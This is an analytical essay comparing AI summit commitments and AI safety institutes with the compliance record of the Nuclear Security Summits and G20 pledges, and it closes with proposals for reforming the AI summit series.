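At Seoul, companies made their own promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leaders "note" in the Seoul Declaration without taking responsibility for it. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish, by the Paris summit in February 2025, a framework setting out which risks from its models it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. If it could not, it would not develop or release the model. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies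 with published frameworks in 2025, out of the twenty signatories. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published within about a week of the summit's opening, though xAI called its document a draft. The deadline evidently mattered to some companies, but the number of frameworks does not show whether a company would hold back a model. Frameworks published later are weaker evidence for the Seoul pledge's influence, because a California law has required large developers to publish one since January 2026 and the EU's code of practice also calls for one.

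### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

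The two governments published slightly different texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and states that the next exchange will take place "by November 2026", which could mean before the month began. The Chinese text uses "AI" and gives the date as "in November 2026".

Part of the pledge described something already done. A day before the announcement, China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during recent trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, and their teams agreed on an incident channel and another round before the end of the year (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). The leaders added their own authority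 and set a month for the next round.

Preparations for the November round went ahead. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The AI safety institutes also work on such testing, but China takes no part in their joint work. UDN gave the date of the meeting as 27 November, and on 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said it was planned for that month.

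Apparently, no news outlet had reported by 4 December that the meeting had taken place. Governments do not announce every meeting of officials, so it is more accurate to mark the exchange as unconfirmed than as missed.

The few remarks on AI in Trump and Xi's hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November do not amount to the "next round" of the dialogue that Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers to, though a lenient tracker might count them. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

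The day after the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. A tracker would have only one official's account on television to check it against.

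The incident channel was still an idea in mid-November, when the leaders were expected to advance it. Its value depends on details that neither announcement settled. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who is at each end of the channel. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the channel would have to handle a case in which AI agents from one country get into the other's infrastructure, and the first country's government has to convince the second that this was not a deliberate attack.

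Two months is a short time to build such a thing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade board that followed the leaders' meeting in May did not meet until 13 November, when it held its first session by video. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

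## What the kept pledges share, and whether the summits caused them

Most AI pledges are too recent to show which kinds of promise governments keep, but the nuclear and G20 pledges are old enough. The 80% completion rate of the 2010 house gifts and the 70% that G20 members scored on their Rio commitments measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that countries took the nuclear promises more seriously. A fair comparison has to use individual pledges.

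### Why the two percentages do not compare

Adjusting for the Toronto group's half marks for work in progress is easy. Other differences are harder to remove:

- Each country wrote its own house gift. The G20 Research Group scores every member on every commitment it selects, including members that accepted the wording reluctantly.
- The house-gift trackers counted steps that countries had finished before the summit, and then allowed nearly two more years. The Toronto analysts count only what members do after the summit, and stop after about a year.
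- The trackers marked every listed pledge, while the Toronto group's one-year rule tends to keep out slow work such as reactor conversions.

Some of these differences raise the house-gift figure and others lower it, so converting one percentage into the other would require an estimate of each effect.

The G20 percentages are also rough. Kirton and Rapson, in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, concede that a score of 0, which they enter as 50%, may represent much higher compliance. According to Kirchner (2016), in *The G20 and Global Governance*, an older study by George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels found a compliance rate of only one-third for economic promises the G7 made between 1975 and 1989. The Toronto group's G7 average is 78%. Governments may have become more reliable, but a stricter method or harder promises in the older study could also explain the gap.

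The legal scholar Benedict Kingsbury (1998) argued in *The Concept of Compliance as a Function of Competing Conceptions* that researchers share no single concept of compliance, because its meaning depends on what a researcher thinks international law is for. Researchers often write as if everyone agreed that it means behaviour that matches a rule.

### Five features of kept and broken pledges

Five things might help a government keep a pledge: a single act that outsiders can check, a deadline, foreign funding, a next summit at which to report, and someone tracking compliance. The table shows which of these were present for nine pledges with well-documented results.

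| Pledge | Single checkable act | Date | Outside money | Next summit | Someone counting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine: give up its uranium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Done, March 2012 |
| Mexico: give up its uranium | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Done, March 2012 |
| China: training centre | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opened March 2016 |
| United States: ratify the 2005 Amendment | Yes | No | None needed | Yes | Yes | Done, July 2015 |
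| Belarus: give up its uranium | Yes | Yes | Expected | Yes | No | Withdrawn, August 2011 |
| Netherlands: make isotopes without highly enriched uranium | Yes | Yes | Offered | Yes | Yes | At least two years late |
| G20, 2008: no new trade barriers | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Broken |
| G20, 2009: phase out fossil fuel subsidies | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not kept |
| G20, 2014: raise output by 2% | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1.2%, as of 2017 |

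All nine pledges were followed by another summit, and outsiders monitored progress on eight of them. Further summits and outside monitoring may help, but they cannot explain why Mexico gave up its uranium while G20 governments went on subsidising fossil fuels.

The nuclear summits also returned to the same subject every two years, and a leader could expect to discuss his or her own country's pledge at the next one. In the G20, each host picks a new theme. Dobson, in *Unpacking the G20*, follows the themes from Saudi Arabia's "opportunities of the 21st century" to Italy's "People, Planet, Prosperity" and India's, which he thinks was probably the vaguest. G20 leaders did repeat the subsidy promise year after year, but repeating a collective promise doesn't press any particular government to explain its own record.

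The best evidence that the prospect of another summit matters is that, after the Nuclear Security Summits ended in 2016, American diplomats could not persuade governments to bring new pledges to the IAEA's conference. This tells us more about why governments make pledges than about why they keep them.

Calling for a single checkable act is the feature that best separates the kept pledges from the broken ones. Governments carried out four of the six pledges that called for one, and none of the three that did not. A uranium shipment is finished once the aircraft lands, whereas a government can break a promise not to raise trade barriers at any time, in any ministry, under pressure from industry. G20 governments can also complete checkable tasks, such as setting up the exchange of tax information, so the weak G20 results in the table are due more to the kind of promise than to the forum.

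All three projects that received foreign money were completed. But the United States paid mainly for removing uranium and equipping buildings, which were checkable anyway, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the task. Belarus, which withdrew its promise after American sanctions, is the exception to both patterns. None of the five features covers relations between the country that promises and the country that pays.

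### Whether dates help

Most surprisingly, governments kept one of the five dated pledges in the table but carried out three of the four undated ones, though slowly. Nine cases chosen for their clear outcomes prove little, but the larger G20 data show the same pattern.

Kirton and Rapson ran a regression on 5,407 compliance scores, covering 277 G20 commitments from 2008 to 2018, and controlled for the year and the size and wealth of each economy. Commitments with a specific date had 15% lower compliance than those without. Compliance was 12% higher for commitments that used strongly binding words such as "pledge", and 4% higher when ministers met on the same subject.

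Other regressions are less clear. Bracht and Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing G7/8, G20 and BRICS Compliance*, found that a timetable of one year or less had no clear effect on G20 compliance, while a longer one was associated with lower scores. In a companion regression published by the G7 Research Group, with 243 observations, longer timetables had a weak positive effect. Policy advice does not always match the results either. For example, an article on the Global Solutions Initiative site, which uses the Toronto data, recommends adding one-year timetables to commitments on money laundering and corruption.

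Kirton and Rapson argue that dated commitments score lower because a date makes a commitment harder to meet. A scorer also can't mark an undated promise as late, so the lower scores do not mean that governments would do more if leaders left the dates out. Countries also fell short of dated targets in the Nuclear Security Summits' collective texts. Loukianova reports that the 2012 communiqué set a target of late 2013 for voluntary steps to reduce the use of highly enriched uranium, and of 2014 for bringing the 2005 Amendment into force. Countries had not fully met either target by 2015.

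The share of G20 commitments with a timeline fell from 38% (36 of 95) at the 2008 Washington summit to 5% (7 of 145) at the 2015 Antalya summit, according to Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov (2018) in *Explaining G20 and BRICS Compliance*.

Kirton and Rapson's whole model explains only about 7% of the variation in scores. They think this may mean that members' actions are largely independent of the commitments their leaders make at summits, which would weaken the case that summits caused the results.

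### Promising what governments already intended

The best-known statement of this problem is Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), which responded to scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment and concluded that punishment hardly matters.

They object that states choose which treaties to make. They compare this to a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its music budget. She finds the same number in each and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier pieces, so a low count of mistakes means little unless she knows how hard the music was.

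For treaties, Downs and colleagues call the equivalent of difficulty "depth of cooperation", meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Because nobody can observe that alternative, Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the position on the day of signing or from the trend in earlier years.

They use a model of two countries to show why shallow agreements would dominate. Each country has a 100% tariff, and both would gain if both cut it. Each would gain more, for a while, by cheating while the other kept its word. The only deterrent is that the other side would then abandon the deal for some number of periods. To sustain a 5% cut, the threatened punishment must last two periods. As cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's value, so the punishment must be longer. Even if it lasts forever, the deepest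 cut both sides will respect in their example is about 37%. Countries unwilling to punish one another will therefore sign shallow agreements and keep them.

Their real examples fit this. The SALT II arms treaty would have let the two superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. They concede exceptions, notably the treaties that cut missiles and conventional forces in Europe around the end of the Cold War, but suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system caused much of that reduction.

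Summit pledges carry no penalties, and each country writes its own house gift, so the argument should apply to them more strongly than to treaties. Much of the record fits it. By February 2012 countries had kept most of their easier 2010 pledges but only one of the eight on uranium and reactors. Governments also broke the G20's trade promise and fell well short of the Brisbane growth target, both of which required real changes in policy.

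Earlier trends also give a rough estimate of how many uranium clean-outs the summits caused. The 17 clean-outs between 1992 and 2009 averaged a little under one a year. At that rate, there would have been five or six more from 2010 to 2015. There were actually eight or ten, depending on the list, so the summits could account for two to four. The estimate is very uncertain. The main American removal programme may already have quickened the pace before the first summit, which would reduce the summits' share. The countries still holding material in 2010 may also have been harder to clear, which would increase it.

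Ukraine, Mexico and Vietnam fit the theory less well. Giving up bomb material was a real departure for them, and they did it without any threat of punishment, probably because outsiders paid much of the cost. Helping a country pay to keep its promise can sway its decision just as threatening to punish it for breaking the promise can, but countries in the model can only threaten one another.

One case in the 1996 article also bears on checkable acts. For more than twenty years an international agency tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, with little success. In 1978 it switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which are much easier to inspect than discharges in mid-ocean, and nearly every owner complied. But Downs and colleagues stress that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. No summit pledge was backed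 by a comparable penalty.

### Intentions can change before the promise

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes were among the scholars whom the 1996 article attacked. In *On Compliance* (1993), they had already denied that anyone could measure how well states comply in general. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but never violated its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no formula for weighing the invasions against the borders it respected. Chayes and Chayes treat states' general tendency to comply as a working assumption and give reasons to think it plausible.

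One reason governments follow rules they have adopted is that officials have little time, and following a rule saves them from recalculating costs and benefits every year. Another is a sense of obligation to keep legal commitments. Neither reason applies well to house gifts, which created no legal rule.

A better reply is Chayes and Chayes's point that negotiating a treaty is partly a process of governments finding out what they want. Before talks on protecting the ozone layer, the American position had to pass through at least eight departments and agencies, each with its own view. The national interest was not fully formed until the end of that process.

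The same thing could have happened before the Nuclear Security Summits, which Obama's adviser Gary Samore wanted as a way to force stalled decisions. If that worked, a country that pledged in Washington only what it already planned to do could have made those plans because it was invited.

The result therefore depends on the baseline date. Most house gifts look shallow when measured against the eve of the summit, but some would look deeper against April 2009, when Obama announced the effort in Prague. Downs and colleagues' definition permits the earlier baseline, since without the summit there would have been no preparation for it. The date of signing, which they suggest as a practical substitute, would miss the effect of that preparation.

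Chayes and Chayes also give an example that supports their critics. Members of the whaling convention complied fully with their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

Political scientists later argued over the same problem with statistics. They studied an IMF rule that bars members who accept it from restricting payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that accepted the rule mostly obeyed it. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) replied that these countries may have differed from the others before they accepted it, including in ways that researchers cannot observe directly. The rule might only screen out governments that would have disobeyed it, and change no one's behaviour.

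Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen states and change their behaviour, so evidence of screening is not evidence against an effect. They also questioned von Stein's statistical method and found that selection explained little of the gap between the two sets of estimates. Their first point also applies to summits. The guest lists favoured countries that were more ready to ratify the 2005 Amendment, but a summit could still have led them to ratify sooner.

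### Causing, hastening or announcing

A summit can cause an action that would never have happened, bring forward one that would have happened later, or merely supply the day on which a leader announces it. A completion rate treats all three alike. They should leave different traces:

| Effect of the summit | Timing | Countries not invited | Earlier plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the action | The total rises and stays higher | Still behind years later | None before the invitation |
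| Brings it forward | Actions bunch before summits, then dip | Catch up later | A plan with a later date, or none |
| Supplies the announcement | Only the announcements bunch | Act at much the same rate | A plan already under way |

The best evidence that the summits sped up action is that participants' ratifications of the 2005 Amendment clustered just before them. Participants' lead over other countries in ratification then narrowed from 40 percentage points in April 2016 to 26 by mid-2018. The summits would have produced this pattern if they had mainly hastened ratification, but the lead would have narrowed anyway because few participants were left to ratify.

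The first summit may well have led to the Chinese training centre, but the last one probably affected only the date of its opening ceremony.

Market researchers have also used timing. Kirchner cites a paper for the European Central Bank by Marco Lo Duca and Livio Stracca, who found no strong or lasting effect of G20 summits on any market they examined. Either the summits decided little that was new, or traders already knew the contents, which is quite possible when officials negotiate for months beforehand. Kirchner also cites Marcel Fratzscher's analysis of 76 G7 statements. Exchange rates tended to move the way the G7 wanted, but Fratzscher concluded that the ministers had been good at spotting currencies that were out of line and had not caused the correction.

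Kirchner compared G20 members' average compliance scores for 2008 to 2013 with their scores on an index of economic freedom from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Countries that scored well on the index in 2008 went on to comply more, but those that complied more did not improve on the index by 2015. He got similar results with indices of prosperity and corruption, and concluded that international cooperation is "a symptom, not a cause" of good domestic policy.

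The first half of this is useful because it suggests that high scores partly reflect the kind of government a country already had. The second half is weaker because few G20 commitments aim to raise a country's economic freedom, so a lack of movement on that index is weak evidence of whether members changed their policies on, for example, climate or employment. The sample is also only about twenty members, and Kirchner, writing in the libertarian Cato Institute's journal, compares them only with one another.

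Uninvited countries would make a better comparison, but the nuclear summits may have affected them too. Some countries that never took part in a summit also cleared out their uranium in those years, which suggests that the removals did not depend on attendance. But these countries were dealing with an American programme that Loukianova calls the "muscle" behind Obama's four-year goal, and the summits may have brought that programme more money and attention. If so, the comparison understates the summits' effect.

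The opposite bias is also possible. CSIS found in 2018 that only countries that had attended the summits had signed the IAEA circulars that came out of them. Resentment among countries that weren't invited may explain some of this apparently strong effect of taking part.

Plans that predate the summits are the most direct evidence on whether the summits caused the kept pledges. Bush and Putin had renewed their joint nuclear security work in third countries at Bratislava in 2005, and Japan's training centre grew out of an older one. But an earlier plan does not prove that the government would have carried it out. Britain, for example, abandoned its centre of excellence. To learn whether a summit pledge makes a project more likely to survive, a researcher would need to list the projects that governments had under way in 2009 and compare how many survived among those they took to Washington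 and those they did not.

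## How far the nuclear and G20 record applies to AI safety institutes

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the AI safety institutes with the Nuclear Security Summit pledges. Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but they usually draw on other parts of nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear field. The precedents she discusses include the secrecy around the wartime bomb project, the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, nuclear deterrence and the IAEA. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws its lessons from case studies of international security agreements.

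Specialists on the nuclear summits have mostly worked on nuclear subjects. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Summits* (2024) proposes similar meetings on disarmament. CSIS observed in 2018 that researchers had drawn few broader lessons from the summits' design.

Two pieces of work come closer. Kirton has applied the G7 compliance scores to AI, but none of the commitments scored so far is about the institutes. Before the Seoul meeting, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues suggested in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit* that governments bring progress reports on their safety initiatives. Countries had done this at the nuclear summits, though Garfinkel and colleagues do not mention it.

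Applying the older record to the institutes is therefore inference, but it still has some value despite the differences between the two fields. Hatz argues that it is useful to learn when a policy that worked for nuclear technology is unlikely to work for AI.

### Opening an institute

Opening an institute is a single act that outsiders can check, like shipping out a reactor's uranium. Governments kept most of the well-documented nuclear pledges of that kind. If institute pledges follow the same pattern, most governments that promise an institute will open one. Eight of ten had done so by the end of 2025.

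That test was easy to pass because governments chose when to make the promise, and nearly all of them put the institute inside an existing organisation. Some of the nuclear training centres took years longer, partly because they needed new buildings.

The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul are a harder test. That promise also required a single checkable act, with a deadline and a summit where missing it would be embarrassing. But according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. The completion rate for all twenty companies was 60% after about a year and a half, lower than the rate for the 2010 house gifts. One likely reason is that a framework commits a company to hold back a model in some circumstances, whereas opening an office commits a government to very little.

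The G7 scores are a rough check on whether some governments are better at keeping digital promises. *G7 France* gives each member's average over 22 scored digital commitments. Britain leads with 90%, followed by the EU with 88% and Canada with 86%. The United States, France and Germany have 76%, Japan 71% and Italy 51%. These scores partly fit the record on AI safety institutes, since Britain's institute has published the most testing, the EU's office has the firmest legal basis, and Italy belongs to the institutes' network only through the EU. But Japan opened its institute nine months before Canada did, so the scores are a weak guide to progress on institutes.

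### Money and access to models

Foreign governments paid for much of the uranium work. No outside government pays for the AI institutes, so they are likely to appear mainly in rich countries and to vary in size with each year's national budget. Their locations so far fit this prediction. Nine of the ten promised institutes belong to rich governments, and the exception, India's, had not opened by the end of 2025. Kenya is the only member of the network that is not a rich country.

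The help offered around AI summits has had other purposes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that Anne Bouverot, who headed the Paris summit, called beforehand for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the United States announced two programmes at New Delhi: a Tech Corps, which is a version of the Peace Corps for AI, and a programme to bring partner countries' companies into the American AI industry. None of these is a fund for testing laboratories. The American programmes announced in 2026 promote the country's own technology abroad, whereas in 2010 Washington paid other countries to give up dangerous nuclear material.

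One advantage of self-funding is that an institute on a national budget can't lose its money in a dispute with another country. Belarus withdrew its uranium pledge after a dispute with the country that would have helped to carry it out. But a self-funded institute can still lose access to the models. Hatz lists the role of private developers among the main differences critics see between AI and nuclear technology. Governments that promised to remove their uranium usually controlled the reactors, while governments that promise to test advanced AI need the consent of companies, many of them in another country.

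Useful work is therefore likely to come mostly from the institutes that companies choose to work with. The published results fit this. The British and American institutes, which have agreements or working relationships with the leading developers, published joint evaluations of named models, while the Japanese and EU bodies began with guidance.

### The changing theme

The nuclear summits kept to one subject, but the AI summits have changed theirs with each host. Seoul added other topics to safety, and CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* finds "some merit" in the complaint that this diluted the series. Paris had five themes, one of which included safety and security, and New Delhi had seven. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the Paris meeting as a turn to "boosterism".

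The AI summits also grew. Britain invited 28 participants to Bletchley, France expected more than 90 countries at its summit, and Indian officials estimated that 250,000 people would attend the New Delhi conference and expo.

If peer pressure sustains pledges, we would expect the institutes to have weakened as safety became a lower priority. The British and American institutes may seem to fit this pattern, since both lost "safety" from their names within months of the Paris summit.

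Domestic politics explains these changes better. The American change followed a new president. Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, partly over national security, but continued to invest in its institute (RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*). An institute can evidently outlast the summit theme that produced it if its government still wants it. The same loss of interest in safety may also have changed both the summits and the institutes, in which case the summits' change of theme did not cause the institutes to change.

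Carnegie Endowment (2023) credited the Bletchley summit with spurring governments to act faster, and noted that the White House issued its executive order on AI in the days before the meeting. Trump revoked the order, but the US AI safety institute survived in altered form. Closing an office is harder than revoking an order, which takes one signature, because it means dismissing staff and giving up the office's contacts with companies.

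One benefit of the wider agenda was that China, which had not signed the Seoul Declaration, signed the Paris one, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes. A summit series that dealt only with testing advanced models might keep attention on its pledges but lose a country that develops many of those models.

### Progress reports

Nearly all participants brought progress reports to the later nuclear summits, but no AI summit appears to ask governments for anything similar. The Seoul signatories said only that they intended to report on progress. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a January 2025 memo led by Oxford researchers (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), listed tracking past commitments among the things a secretariat or an interim meeting could do, which suggests that nobody was doing it systematically. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still described the secretariat as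 ad hoc in an update eighteen months later.

Researchers have checked which companies published the frameworks they promised, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines an earlier set of company promises. Nobody has done the same for governments' commitments in the Seoul texts, perhaps because those are so vague.

Without reports, a government that quietly cuts its institute's budget or staff would probably face few questions from other governments. The existing record can't confirm or refute this, because outsiders know little about most institutes' budgets.

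Reports like those from the Nuclear Security Summits would be of limited use, because countries seldom mentioned promises they had dropped. It would be more useful for each institute to fill in a one-page form with its budget, staff numbers, legal basis and the number of models it had tested before release. Countries rejected a common template in the nuclear case, but the institutes may find it easier to agree on one because there are only about ten of them and they already work together on common methods.

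### Who would take over the pledges

When the nuclear summits ended, leaders handed their work to four other bodies and the IAEA, which was founded more than fifty years before the first summit. The main treaty the summits promoted, the 2005 Amendment, also predated them. The AI institutes have only their young network, which is based on a mission statement.

With AI, the summits came first, and any organisation would have to grow out of them. Velasco and colleagues call this a "reverse" path. States usually set up an organisation by treaty, and its secretariat then convenes the summits, as happens with the UN climate conferences.

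*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out how that might happen, in five stages:

1. The institutes test the next generation of advanced models.
2. Their network sets up ways to share data and test together.
3. The summits turn the results into common safeguards.
4. An international agency begins to check that companies and states follow them.
5. The agency tries out audits of data centres.

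In support, the paper points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The comparison is fair up to a point, but safeguards are meant to prevent the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, which is a different task from nuclear security. The agency could still only advise on nuclear security when the Nuclear Security Summits ended, so the summits are not an example of a summit series turning voluntary pledges into an inspection system.

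The years after the last Nuclear Security Summit in 2016 suggest that if the AI summits ended, technical cooperation would probably continue but countries would stop making new pledges. Canada and South Korea both opened their institutes within days of the network's first meeting, a sign that meetings of officials can prompt simple steps.

Neither China nor India belongs to the network, which limits what it could borrow from the nuclear and G20 record. Jeffrey Ding's research on American cooperation with Russia and China over nuclear safety, as described by Hatz, found that sharing information about complex technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Sharing methods of testing for dangerous AI abilities seems likely to raise the same problem.

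The UN is another possible successor. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The Dialogue is too new to have a record on pledges.

### Testing has no end point

Although opening an AI safety institute is a single act, like a uranium removal, the institute's work is ongoing, like that of the nuclear training centres. It has to test each new model, and its results become less useful as developers release new versions and users find new ways around the safeguards.

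The institutes' work also resembles the G20's promises on trade barriers and fuel subsidies in that governments have to keep it up continuously. Governments broke those promises largely because keeping them hurt domestic industries or consumers. Testing models has so far cost industry little, and companies gain from learning about flaws in private. Pledges to test would be harder to keep if a result gave a government reason to delay a profitable product, or if a rival country's models were reaching the market untested.

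Britain's institute has kept up this kind of work best, and the American one has also continued testing. Most of the others have published too little to judge.

Taken together, the likenesses and differences give four expectations, each of which later events could contradict.

| Outcome | Expectation if the older record carries over | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Nearly every promised institute opens | Australia or India still without a working institute at the Geneva summit in June 2027 |
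| Funding | Institutes stay concentrated in rich countries and depend on yearly budgets | A foreign government or international fund paying for testing laboratories |
| Useful work | Tests of unreleased models stay with the few institutes that companies admit | Several more institutes publishing such tests |
| Survival | Institutes that have opened outlast a change of government, perhaps with a new purpose, while those only announced may not | A government closing a working institute |

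The survival row has the weakest evidence, a contrast between Britain's nuclear centre of excellence, which never opened, and the Asian centres, which outlasted the summits. Among the AI institutes, only the American one has been through a change between presidents with such different views on AI.

### Proposals for reforming the summits

The 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues has thirty authors, one of whom, Henry de Zoete, led Britain's preparations for Bletchley and the creation of its institute. They judge the early summits a success, and say the series caused some countries to give AI governance a higher priority. To keep it going, they recommend:

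- a yearly summit, with a smaller meeting in between for ministers and technical experts to check progress on earlier promises
- a small permanent team to support each host in turn
- a core track on advanced AI for a limited group of countries and the leading companies, and a wider track on AI's public benefits
- hosts chosen two years ahead, with the past, present and next hosts planning together (a "troika")
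- regular contact with the UN and the institutes' network

Their models are mainly the G7, the G20 and the climate conferences, and do not include the nuclear summits. The 2026 update argues again for most of these steps. It reports that hosts are now scheduled through 2028, which the memo expressed hope of seeing within six months, but that the agenda still depends on each host.

The nuclear experience supports keeping a core track on one subject and checking progress between summits. Regular reports showed which house gifts countries had carried out, though they do not show that reporting made countries act. The gap between AI summits has grown from six months to sixteen, the interval between New Delhi and Geneva, so an interim meeting has more to do than when the memo came out. That is still shorter than the two years between nuclear summits.

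There is less support for the troika. The G20 has one, yet when its members reviewed their own work in 2025, they still complained of a lack of continuity between presidencies. The nuclear summits, the G7 and the G20 all managed without a permanent team, so there is no direct precedent for one. Such a team might help most when a host has little interest in safety, but the host would still control the agenda, and a small team could hardly force a subject onto it.

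Velasco and colleagues suggest sixteen possible members for the core track. These are every member of the institutes' network except Kenya, plus seven other countries, including China and India, the two most important countries missing from the network. Countries left out of the nuclear summits resented the selective guest list, and the core track risks repeating that problem. The memo's wider track is meant to soften this, but countries outside the core would have no part in setting the core agenda.

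Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, argues instead that the main summit has become too crowded to produce an agreement. It argues that solutions will come from smaller expert or regional meetings and that larger gatherings could adopt them later, an approach it calls "splintering to scale". Its examples include scientist-led reports, work on technical standards and civil society efforts to agree on "red lines" for unacceptable risks. It does not call for abolishing the summits, and concedes that an imperfect one is better than none.

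At the Nuclear Security Summits, small groups of willing countries promised more through gift baskets than all the participants could agree on. These pledges spread much less well, since few countries besides China and India joined the 2014 pledge on IAEA guidance after its first signatories. Expert meetings also lack the leaders whose attendance, in Gary Samore's account, forced ministries to decide.

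Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, is more sceptical about what a summit can do. In *What AI Summits Are For*, written on the way to New Delhi, he expects a summit to produce conversations if it goes well, announcements if it goes as expected and "empty words" if it goes badly. He argues that America and China will govern the technology themselves and resist attempts by others to set its pace. He would use the summits to help governments improve their national AI strategies, through trade deals, industrial policy and plans for adopting AI.

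Leicht is largely right that announcements are what summits produce, but many nuclear announcements led to real changes, such as the removal of Ukraine's uranium. The results depended mainly on what was announced, so a host that wanted lasting results could press for acts that outsiders can check. Leicht's preference for national strategies has a less encouraging precedent in the national growth strategies that G20 members brought to Brisbane. By 2017 these had delivered, at best, little more than half of the promised gain. The comparison is only partial because Leicht proposes discussion rather than a joint target.

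Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, complains of "summit pageantry" and wants summits to lead to binding agreements and each international forum to keep to its own niche. The nuclear summits helped with one binding agreement by giving governments a date by which to ratify the 2005 Amendment. But negotiators had finished that text five years before the first summit, and the summits never produced a treaty of their own. The closest equivalent for AI is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Csernatoni welcomes as legally binding but criticises for its few obligations and weak enforcement. A summit could press governments to ratify it, but ratification would not oblige them to keep an institute open.
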